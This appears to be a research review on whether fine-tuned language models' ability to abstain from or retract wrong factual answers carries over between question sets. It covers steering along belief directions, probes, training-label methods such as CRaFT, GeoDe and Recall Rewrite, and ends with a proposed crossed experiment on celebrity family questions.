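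On both test sets, the probes gave high scores to the answers that Llama-3.1-8B went on to keep and low scores to those it retracted, whether or not the answers were correct. Wrong answers that the model kept scored much like correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B showed the same pattern on Wikidata, but they retracted under 3% of their wrong Celebrity answers, too few to check for the pattern there.

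This is good evidence that some signal in the model carries over from one question set to another. However, that signal predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. A general skill of retraction needs a signal that predicts correctness, or some way of making the shared signal match correctness more closely.

Uncertainty doesn't explain the retractions either. Yang and Jia tested whether three uncertainty measures predicted which Wikidata answers the model would retract, and the AUROCs were between 0.505 and 0.533, where chance is 0.5. Uncertainty can still be informative about correctness. In Terven and colleagues' tests, an untrained model's own confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. But Yang and Jia's result suggests that untrained models make little use of such information when they retract.

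Llama's activations do contain information about whether its Wikidata answers are correct. Yang and Jia trained a separate probe on the model's right and wrong answers, and it classified 82% of answers correctly in-distribution. They then steered the model towards disbelief when this probe labelled an answer wrong, and towards belief when it labelled the answer right. Without fine-tuning, the model retracted 74% of its wrong Wikidata answers with 81% precision, which implies it also retracted about 18% of the correct ones.

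Yang and Jia report this result only for Wikidata. It would be easy to test whether the same probe also detects wrong answers about celebrities' families.

### How steering changes what the model writes

Part of steering's effect is to change whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Yang and Jia changed the hidden state only at the answer's last token (a word or part of one). On Wikidata, Llama stopped immediately after the answer 74% of the time without steering, 0.2% when steered towards disbelief and 99% when steered towards belief. On Celebrity, the figures were 60%, 2% and 88%, in the same order. A model that keeps writing may add where the person was born, which can reveal that its answer was wrong.

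There is a second effect, which Yang and Jia isolated by adding "is" after the answer so that the model had to continue. When a model writes a new token, its attention mechanism draws on earlier ones. Attention weights determine how much it draws from each, and value vectors determine what it gets. The researchers copied one or the other from a steered model into an unsteered one:

| Llama-3.1-8B, with "is" added | Wrong Wikidata answers retracted | Wrong Celebrity answers retracted |
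|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57% | 14% |
| Attention weights copied | 59% | 16% |
| Value vectors copied | 98% | 56% |
| Full steering towards disbelief | 97% | 82% |

The value vectors accounted for the whole effect on Wikidata and more than half of it on Celebrity. Steering therefore works largely by changing the information about the answer available to later tokens, and much of this mechanism carries over. But precision was close to 50% wherever recall was high, so steering made the model retract more answers without making it better at choosing which ones to retract.

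The belief direction also affected mathematics. Yang and Jia took 188 grade-school problems that Llama had got wrong and applied steering around the first mistaken token. Llama then solved 38% of them when steered towards disbelief and 18% when steered towards belief. Since steering towards belief also corrected some answers, part of the gain probably came from disturbing the calculation in either direction. The 20-point difference is therefore the better measure of the direction's own effect.

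### The same direction after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning apparently kept retraction tied to the old belief direction rather than building a separate mechanism, because vectors taken from the original models still controlled the fine-tuned ones. Steering towards belief cut recall on Wikidata from 79% to 20% for Qwen and from 85% to 24% for Olmo.

When the Llama model that Yang and Jia fine-tuned on Celebrity questions was steered towards belief, its recall on new Celebrity questions fell from 90% to 58%, and the false-retraction rate implied by their figures fell from 10% to about 4%. The untrained model also retracted about 4% of correct answers, but only 15% of wrong ones. Fine-tuning therefore made the model better at distinguishing wrong Celebrity answers from correct ones, as well as more likely to retract. The equivalent comparison on Wikidata couldn't separate these two effects, because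 the steered and untrained models behaved almost identically there.

Yang and Jia also applied the original belief probes, without retraining them, to the fine-tuned models. The probes' scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had before fine-tuning. They argue that the models had learned more accurate beliefs, not just a new way of ending a response.

All this evidence is in-distribution. After training on Wikidata alone, Llama retracted only 34% of its wrong Celebrity answers. Yang and Jia do not report that model's belief-probe scores on the Celebrity questions. If the scores stayed high for wrong answers, training had failed to correct the belief, but if they fell, the belief had improved and the model still wasn't retracting, which a lower threshold for retracting might fix.

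Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can sharpen the signal on tasks outside the training data, though their training was much broader. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 41 datasets to judge whether answers were correct, then applied the original model's probes to the fine-tuned model's hidden states on new tasks. Accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for the logistic-regression probe and from 70% to 74% for the mass-mean probe.

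### Wikidata directions on celebrity questions

Yang and Jia compared the general belief direction with two others they derived from Llama's Wikidata training set: the average difference between answers the model retracted and answers it kept, and the average difference between wrong and correct answers. They steered every Celebrity answer along each direction in turn.

The second column below is their recall. The third is calculated from their precision and the 413 wrong and 413 correct answers their figures imply. The last column is the false-retraction rate of a model that keeps the unsteered model's retractions and adds random ones until it reaches the same recall.

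| Direction | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted | Correct answers retracted, if extra retractions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15% | 4% | – |
| General belief | 77% | 83% | 74% |
| Wikidata, retraction | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Wikidata, correctness | 56% | 42% | 50% |

Yang and Jia conclude from their Celebrity results that the Wikidata directions generalise poorly. Those directions had lower recall than the general direction. But the general direction was the worst of the three at telling wrong answers from correct ones. It made the model retract a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, while both Wikidata directions did better than random.

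Yang and Jia, though, steered every answer to test whether belief causes retraction, and a vector that made the model retract everything would have fully succeeded for that purpose. It would therefore be unfair to call their vector a failed error detector.

Their conclusion holds up better as a claim about how strongly each direction pushes the model to retract. These are the shares of all answers that Llama retracted:

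| Direction | Wikidata | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| General belief | 90% | 80% |
| Wikidata, retraction | 73% | 59% |
| Wikidata, correctness | 78% | 49% |

All three directions had less effect on Celebrity, and the Wikidata ones weakened more. For suppressing retraction, however, the Wikidata directions carried over at least as well as the general one. The unsteered model retracted 79 Celebrity answers. Yang and Jia reduced that to 23 by steering towards belief with the general direction, and to 3 and 6 by reversing the Wikidata directions.

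The Wikidata directions hardly separated wrong answers from correct ones on Wikidata itself. The retraction direction made the model retract 73% of wrong answers and 72% of correct ones, and the correctness direction 79% and 77%. Their better false-retraction rates on Celebrity therefore also don't show that they contain a transferable error signal. Those rates may be better because a weaker push leaves more influence to whatever already made the model doubt some of its answers.

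The strength of the push is hard to compare across the three directions. Yang and Jia used the same layers and α for all three, but the push also depends on the length of each vector. They chose these settings for the general direction, using ten wrong Wikidata answers, and found that they also worked best for the Wikidata directions among the settings they tried. An ROC curve for each direction, drawn by varying α, would show whether one discriminates better or only pushes harder.

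The Wikidata retraction direction also picked up a wording pattern. About 57% of the retractions it produced on Wikidata added a phrase such as "'s friend" or "'s son" to the name, so that the answer was no longer the person named. The judging model counted these responses as retractions. Only 18% of the retracted training examples had this form, but just 1% of the others did, and the average difference between the two groups evidently captured it. People who think abstention stays tied to its training data worry about this kind of shortcut, and here it appeared in the hidden states.

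### Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another

The steering experiments cover only a few question sets. Studies of probes cover many more, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

Liu and colleagues first trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A logistic regression probe reached 82% accuracy on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The mass-mean probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored 63% on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

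They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three other kinds. Average accuracy rose to about 70%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a single boundary in the hidden states may separate true from false answers across tasks. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since as few as ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

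Three of the eight test sets are closed-book. These are the accuracies of the logistic-regression probe for Llama 2 7B:

| Test set | Asking the model | Probe trained on other tasks | Probe also trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 71% | 75% |
| SciQ | 82% | 77% | 83% |

The probe lost only three to six points when its training contained no closed-book questions of this kind, which supports a shared signal. But on average it scored only about one point higher than asking the model did, and the mass-mean probe did little better. Some of the shared signal may just be the judgement the model already gives when asked. The advantage over asking was larger for Mistral-7B, nearly eight points for the mass-mean probe, but this was a base model without chat training and may have been bad at answering such a question.

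In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a particular skill. They used ten datasets and four models, and trained each probe on a single dataset. The probes read the hidden state at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. Most probes did better than chance on other datasets, but they rarely did better than a simple measure based on the raw scores the model gave to the answer's tokens.

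Their scoring could also make transfer look better than it was. If a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones on a new dataset, they reversed its score, so it could never fall below 0.5. This is reasonable for testing whether a direction contains any information, but a developer without labelled answers from the new dataset wouldn't know to reverse the score, and would tend to retract right answers and keep wrong ones.

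Orgad and colleagues did find some successful transfer among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set about film roles, all of which test recall of facts. These exceptions matter most here because Wikidata and Celebrity also test recall. A model could have separate error signals for arithmetic, sentiment and facts and still use the same signal for questions about birthplaces and daughters.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a probe trained on one dataset often fails on a different kind of task. Liu and colleagues also found that training on varied data improves the probe, which Orgad and colleagues didn't test.

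### Hard questions and wrong answers

Like R-Tuning's labels, a probe may partly reflect how hard the questions are. When Orgad and colleagues probed models on TriviaQA, most of the signal was available from the question alone. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 for Mistral-7B and 0.77 for Llama 3 8B when it read the hidden state at the end of the question, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 at the end of the answer.

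A model can decline a question in advance using only a signal about the question. To retract an answer, it needs a signal about that particular answer, because it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, and it should retract only the wrong answer.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, removed most of the clues that a probe can get from the question. They had two older models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions the models got right about half the time, so that the same question could supply both right and wrong answers. They trained a small neural network as a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then tested it on questions from a quiz website left out of the training data. Its average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the model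 and layer.

On an earlier dataset of simple true and false statements, the same kind of probe had reached 83% for Llama 2, even on topics left out of its training. Many of the false statements came from random substitutions, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Servedio and colleagues argue that such falsehoods are too unlike the mistakes models make.

The result is evidence against a general error signal, but it doesn't clearly show a failure of transfer, because the probes had also trained on the models' own TriviaQA answers and were poor at detecting the signal to begin with. This may be partly because they read the last token of each response, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the signal strongest in the answer itself. Correct and incorrect answers were also unusually hard to tell apart, since the researchers had selected questions on which the models wavered.

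Servedio and colleagues' criticism is also relevant to the belief probe. The probe trained on wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo, so it may have learned to detect whether an answer looks plausible to the model, as the model's own mistakes usually do. That would explain why the probe gave high scores to the wrong answers Llama did not retract. Yang and Jia suggest that probes may do poorly on new datasets because they put all wrong answers in one class, even though the ones the model will retract look different from the ones it won't.

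Newer work has not settled the matter. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for linear probes on three models and four benchmarks. The probes were tested on held-out parts of the same benchmarks, so these scores don't show whether the signal transfers between datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, added a few trainable vectors to the input of Qwen3 models. Their method outperformed ordinary linear probes in-distribution on quiz questions, maths problems and medical questions, but they found that reliable transfer between very different datasets remained difficult. That is consistent with separate signals for separate skills, but it doesn't show how well a probe would transfer between two sets of questions about people.

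### Famous names and missing facts

A model may also carry a signal for whether a name is familiar, separate from any signal about its answers. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) broke down the activations of Gemma models into features, directions that each respond to something fairly specific. Some features were active for entities familiar to the model and others for unfamiliar ones, and they worked across several categories, including films and cities. Strengthening an "unknown" feature could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities, while strengthening a "known" feature could make it invent details about unfamiliar ones.

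Anthropic's 2025 study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku described a related mechanism, in which features that lead the model to decline are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore give a false answer when it recognises a name but lacks the fact asked for. In one example, it credited a well-known AI researcher with a paper he hadn't written.

Familiarity works as a signal across subjects, so it could help abstention transfer, but it could also cause the wrong answers that abstention is supposed to prevent. For example, a model may have learned a lot about a famous singer but nothing about the singer's daughter. If it is asked for the daughter's name, the singer's familiar name could still stop it from answering "I don't know".

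The Celebrity questions differ a little because they usually give a lesser-known parent and ask for the famous child. Yang and Jia adapted them from research on the "reversal curse", the finding that models can often name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. An unfamiliar parent should make it easier for a model to decline to answer. Retraction could fail if the model answers with a familiar celebrity and treats that familiarity as evidence that the answer is right.

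Yang and Jia didn't measure known-entity features on either dataset, so their results can't show whether this happens. A direct test would measure how active the features are on the names in wrong Celebrity answers, and check whether the model retracts fewer of those answers when the features are more active. If it does, weakening the features should make it retract more wrong answers without a similar rise for correct ones. Running the test on a model fine-tuned only on Wikidata would show whether familiar names help explain its low recall on Celebrity.

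## What training data must contain for abstention to transfer

Researchers have proposed many features that abstention data should have, but they have tested few one at a time. In the table below, "shown" means an experiment changed one feature and kept the rest nearly the same. "Suggested" means the results fit the idea but something else changed too, and "supposed" means the idea is reasonable but untested.

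| The training data should have | Standing |
|---|---|
| Enough questions with answers, alongside the refusals | Shown |
| Answers that contain only facts the model knows | Shown, for one small model |
| No doubtful cases | Shown, for one model on two question sets |
| Labels made from the model being trained | Suggested |
| Labels that stay right while fine-tuning changes the model | Suggested |
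| Several subjects and sources | Suggested |
| Several relations and question forms | Supposed |
| Several prompts and refusal wordings | Supposed |

### Labels from the model being trained

Labels made for one model are partly wrong for another. The results of Cheng and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 on labels made for Mistral and Baichuan, imply these rates on TriviaQA:

| Labels made for | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined |
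|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 84% | 43% |
| Mistral | 92% | 61% |
| Baichuan | 97% | 81% |

Both rates rose, as they would if the extra "I don't know" labels in the borrowed sets had only made Llama 2 more cautious. If Llama 2's confidence follows bell curves of equal width for known and unknown questions, the two curves are 1.18 standard deviations apart with its own labels, 1.13 with Mistral's and 0.95 with Baichuan's. By this estimate, Mistral's labels made Llama 2 refuse much more but only slightly worse at telling known questions from unknown ones. A fairer test would give all three sets the same number of "I don't know" labels.

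Borrowed labels may work this well because models tend to know the same things. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. They trained linear probes to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. For two of the three models, another model's states worked about as well. A model's own states were consistently better, by around 5%, only on questions where the two models disagreed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for two models of about 70 billion parameters, which predicted each other's correctness on exam questions about as well as their own.

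These experiments changed which model did the predicting, but the labels always described the model that gave the answers. They therefore don't show that one model's labels can be used for another. With 80% agreement between two models' labels, one in five labels taken from one would be wrong for the other.

They do suggest that a model can fit most of its own labels by learning which questions are hard for models in general, without relying on its own memory. Adding questions on which similar models disagree might help, provided that the questions cover several models and each model is right on some that the others get wrong. Nobody seems to have tried this for abstention.

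The labels also have to record whether the model can answer the question. Trust-Align's labels depended on whether the supplied documents contained an answer, not on whether the model would find it. In the *Minecraft* test, the 3B version declined 395 answerable questions. According to Thakur and colleagues, the model it was trained from got 43% of those right. Their totals imply that this starting model got 57% of the other answerable questions right, so the refusals were only loosely related to which questions the model could answer.

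### When fine-tuning changes what the model knows

Labels can also go out of date during training. Fine-tuning sometimes brings out an answer that the model couldn't give before, but the question is still labeled "I don't know". Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this a dynamic conflict. They also describe a static conflict, in which two questions with nearly the same hidden state have opposite labels. In their view, both conflicts lead the model to refuse questions it could answer.

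Their method, CRaFT, has four steps for open questions:

1. The model answers each question ten times. The researchers record how often it is right and how similar its answers are.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on questions that it already answers correctly and consistently. They call this rehearsal training.
3. The copy answers all the questions again. The researchers drop any question that the original model mostly got wrong and the copy gets right more often.
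4. Of the remaining questions, they keep the known ones with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers. The unknown ones get "I don't know", and the original model trains on the result.

After one rehearsal on MMLU, correctness improved for 69% of the questions on which Llama3-8B had scored below 0.5. That figure overstates the problem for closed-book questions. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues measured correctness as the probability of the right option, so even a tiny increase counted as an improvement. On TriviaQA, where they counted right answers out of ten, the share of questions that improved was between 12% and 23% by their figures, depending on the size of the rehearsal.

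They scored the finished models as follows:

score = % right − % wrong × (original % right / original % wrong)

A model that withheld its original answers at random would score zero. The results below are for Llama3-8B, trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with permission to refuse | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | −21.8 | −11.7 |
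| Fine-tuned with the usual abstention labels | 18.8 | −0.1 |
| Fine-tuned with CRaFT | 21.5 | 0.4 |

CRaFT's advantage on TriviaQA nearly disappeared on Natural Questions, where just telling the original model that it could refuse worked better. Fine-tuning on TriviaQA answers alone cut the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 40% to 21%, so the training seems to have damaged the model's answers as well, and poor abstention may not be the main reason for the weak result. CRaFT did carry over on multiple-choice questions, scoring 21.4 on a new set of science questions, compared with 12.2 with the usual labels.

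### Enough correct answers

A training set made up only of refusals would teach a model to refuse everything. An and colleagues tested mixtures of answers and refusals, keeping the training set at 20,000 questions and varying the share with answers. As that share rose, the models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and on SciQ, which the models hadn't trained on, and weaker on Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

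Adding refusals to the training data can increase abstention with only a modest loss of accuracy. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), raising the share of abstention data from 10% to 50% while teaching models new facts increased abstention by nearly 53% and lowered accuracy on general questions by 6.2%. But changing the mixture mainly changes how cautious the model is. An and colleagues found no proportion that eliminated both over-abstention and wrong answers.

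### Answers the model already knows

If a training answer contains facts the model doesn't know, the model learns to write such facts anyway, which is practice in guessing. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed those facts from 3,468 ordinary chat examples before fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. Their method is called Recall Rewrite:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits each training answer into separate claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
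2. For every remaining claim, it writes five questions, and the untrained Qwen model answers each one twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

About 79% of the factual claims passed. To find out whether the content of the answers mattered, Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals at 302 and the number of answers at 1,777, and changed only the share of known claims within the answers. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people:

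| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims supported by Wikipedia, in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 43% of the biographies and another under 1%. The refusal rate in the training data therefore isn't the only thing that determines how often a model refuses. Making half the claims unknown was enough to eliminate nearly all refusals, which suggests that a few hundred "I don't know" examples can't offset answers that train a model to guess. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of unknown claims.

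This is also evidence of transfer, since the training data was general chat and the test was on biographies. With the full method, the model refused to write 252 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers. Nearly all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had invented facts. The model trained with the full method also made about half as many supported claims, 2,561 instead of 5,061.

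Becker and colleagues then used UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions contain false premises (FalseQA), are about invented concepts (NEC), or are ordinary questions with random nouns replaced by things that don't exist (RefuNQ). Each cell compares ordinary fine-tuning with Recall Rewrite, and the last column is derived from the other two.

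| Test | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 83.1% → 74.0% | 56.6% → 64.1% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 79.0% → 71.4% | 43.9% → 66.3% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 67.7% → 62.6% | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24% → 47% |

Recall rose and precision fell on FalseQA and the other two datasets. The model mostly became more cautious, since the share of questions it handled correctly fell by about 2 points on FalseQA and rose by only 3 to 4 points on the others. Some refusals of answerable questions may be justified, because a 4B model won't know every answer, but others clearly aren't. In a separate test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

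### Removing doubtful cases

The remaining answers and refusals can still include lucky guesses and one-off mistakes. An and colleagues call their way of removing these GeoDe, short for geometric denoising. It works as follows:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a grader sorts them into known and unknown.
2. The researchers fit a linear probe that separates the two groups by their hidden states, *x*. The probe has weights *w* and an offset *b*, and its boundary lies where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0.
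3. For each of the other 77,600 or so training questions, they compute the distance to that boundary, |*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*.
4. They keep the farthest 25%, about 19,000 questions.
5. Questions on the "known" side keep the correct answer, and those on the "unknown" side get "I don't know".
6. The model trains on these questions in the usual supervised way.

Suppose *w* is (3, 4) and *b* is −5, so ‖*w*‖ is 5. A question at (3, 4) lies 4 units from the boundary on the known side, and one at (−1, −3) lies 4 units away on the unknown side. GeoDe would keep both and drop a question at (1, 1), which is 0.4 units away.

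The probe can read the hidden state at the end of the question or after the model's answer. The results below are for Llama3-8B with the probe at the end of the question. All three methods used only TriviaQA for training. The combined score is the harmonic mean of answering F1 and abstention F1.

| Test set | R-Tuning | Probe's labels, no filtering | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
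| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |

GeoDe gained about five points over R-Tuning on each new set, compared with under three on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, most of the gain came from letting the probe choose the labels, while on SciQ most of it came from the filtering. On SimpleQA, the probe's labels hurt performance until the filter removed the doubtful ones.

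The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B. GeoDe beat R-Tuning by 2.9 points on Natural Questions but only 0.5 on SciQ and 0.7 on SimpleQA.

An and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on equally large groups of questions at different distances from the boundary, which is the best evidence that the filtering itself matters:

| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
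| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Those with ten tries all right or all wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |

The last row shows a simpler method, sampling ten answers, which achieves much of the benefit without a probe. When the probe read the hidden state after the answer, GeoDe scored 75.6 and 60.0, no better than sampling.

Keeping 25% gave the best scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Keeping 75% lowered the scores by about two to three points, and keeping 6.25% lowered them by about nine, probably because that left fewer than 5,000 questions. On SciQ, 12.5% worked best, so the ideal share for the training source may not suit other questions.

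### Several sources

Adding sources of training data should make shortcuts less reliable, but a fair test has to keep the total number of examples fixed. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the extra data rather than the greater variety.

No published experiment appears to do this for closed-book abstention. The nearest one, in *You Only Pass Once* by Luo, He and colleagues (2026), concerns whether a supplied text contains enough information. They left Qwen2.5-7B's weights unchanged and trained a small network to edit its activations, so that the model chose one of two answers or "cannot answer". They trained one version on 2,000 items from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, and another on 1,000 items from MuSiQue and 1,000 from αNLI, which asks for the more plausible of two explanations. They tested both on HellaSwag.

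Adding the second source cut over-abstention on HellaSwag from 27% to 10% and raised the share of items handled correctly from 68.2% to 74.4%. But resetting the MuSiQue-only model's threshold also brought it to 74.4%, so the extra variety only corrected the threshold. Training on αNLI alone gave 72.6%, nine fewer correct items out of 500 than the mixture. The original model, with a suitable prompt and a reset threshold, did better than all of these, at 78.4%.

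Which sources are used may matter as much as how many there are. Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a passage contains the answer, using passages half of which did. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights.

| Trained on | Tested on the same source | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| RepLiQA | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 94.2% | 67.7% |
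| MuSiQue, full | 81.6% | 82.9% |

The model with the lowest score on its own source did best on SQuAD. A nearly perfect score in training may mean that the source contains an easy cue that other sources lack. But the original model scored 85.6% on SQuAD when asked directly, so training on these sources did not help there.

Luo and colleagues found that a fixed direction in the activations lost an average of 2.3 points when moved to a new dataset, while LoRA lost 22. This favours setting the threshold separately, but the comparison was uneven because they set the direction's threshold to the median score on each new dataset and made no such adjustment for LoRA. The median is the right threshold only if half the questions are unanswerable.

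Results from larger collections of datasets are consistent with the two-source test, but they don't control for size. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to judge whether answers were correct. Its accuracy on eight other datasets averaged 57% when it was trained on TruthfulQA alone and 78% when it was trained on 41 datasets. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which tests abstention when models read text in images, probes trained on the most comprehensive dataset transferred best. Zhang and colleagues reported a gain from multi-task R-Tuning but didn't compare it with a single-dataset version.

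### Relations, question forms, prompts and wordings

The argument for training on several relations is that a model has to recall different facts to catch different mistakes. If all the training questions concern professions and birthplaces, the model can often catch its mistakes by recalling where somebody was born. To retract a wrong answer about a celebrity's mother, it has to recall a family connection, which its training has not rewarded. Adding questions about marriages, employers and authorship might teach it to check whichever fact the question depends on, but nobody has isolated the effect.

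The effect of question form is also untested. A developer could test it by asking for the same fact with one condition or two, or by naming either person in a relationship, while keeping everything else the same.

Varying the prompt has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues left the permission to refuse out of half the training prompts, but refusals still depended on that permission. An and colleagues trained with a single instruction and tested with a similar one, followed by six worked examples, three of which were refusals. Their gains could therefore shrink when a user types only a question.

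Cheng and colleagues varied the prompt so that a user could make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. They made training sets with ten different thresholds and put the corresponding confidence level in front of each question. On Natural Questions, the resulting model's truthful rate was only about two points higher than that of the model with one threshold.

An and colleagues used "I don't know" as the only refusal in their training data, and their trained models never refused in any other way. Cheng and colleagues also trained on one fixed sentence, but one of their models sometimes rephrased it when asked about invented entities, so they had to search for a shorter phrase to count its refusals. Neither group compared training on one wording with training on several. A single wording makes refusals easy to count, but using several might keep the model from tying abstention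 to one string of words.

### A crossed design

The following experiment is a new proposal, not a published study. It asks whether the low recall of Yang and Jia's Wikidata-trained Llama on celebrity questions comes from the fame of the person named or from the direction of the relation. In the usual celebrity questions these go together, because the question names a little-known parent and asks for a famous child. Adding families in which the parent is the famous one separates them:

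| | Question names the famous relative | Question names the little-known relative |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a parent | Name a parent of Tom Cruise | Name a parent of Kate Perugini |
| Asks for a child | Name a child of Charles Dickens | Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer |

The bottom right cell matches the usual celebrity questions, so the main version leaves it out of training:

1. Sample answers from the model being trained until every cell has enough right and wrong ones. Keep a wrong answer only if verification questions show that the model could catch it.
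2. Make exactly half the answers in each cell wrong. Use only the model's own answers, unlike Yang and Jia, who topped up their sets with correct answers from the dataset.
3. Fine-tune one copy on 400 answers from each of the other three cells, and a reference copy on 300 from each of all four. Both then train on 1,200 answers.
4. Test both copies on 600 answers from the bottom right cell, about families that appear in neither training set. Record recall, the false-retraction rate and the probability that the model assigns to retracting.
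5. Take another 300 graded answers from that cell and use them to reset the first copy's threshold, so that its false-retraction rate matches the reference copy's.
6. Repeat with each of the other cells left out, and with several random seeds.

Fixing the base rate makes precision comparable across cells. It also removes a shortcut. Half the answers are right even when the question names somebody obscure or asks for a child, so a model can't reduce its training error by retracting every answer to such questions.

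Suppose the reference copy retracts 80% of the wrong answers and 15% of the correct ones in the bottom right cell. The three views then predict roughly the following for the copy that never trained on that cell. The figures are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| View | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted | Wrong answers retracted after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention is a general skill | 78% | 15% | 78% |
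| Abstention stays tied to its training data | 35% | 15% | 35% |
| Confidence transfers, but the threshold doesn't | 40% | 2% | 78% |

We can distinguish the last two using the false-retraction rate and the reset, but not recall alone, because a model recovers if its threshold was misplaced but not if it has lost discrimination. If the reference copy also does badly, even direct training on that kind of question didn't help, so the problem isn't transfer.

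Training on one, two and three cells, always with 1,200 answers in total, would provide the missing test of whether variety matters. However, the design cannot separate the fame of the person in the question from the fame of the answer. Every family has one famous member and one obscure one, so whenever the question names an obscure person, the right answer is famous. Separating the two effects would require families with two famous members.

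If retraction carries over to the left-out cell but still doesn't carry over from Wikidata to the celebrity set, fame and direction probably don't explain the failure. The next step would be to vary the number of conditions in the question.
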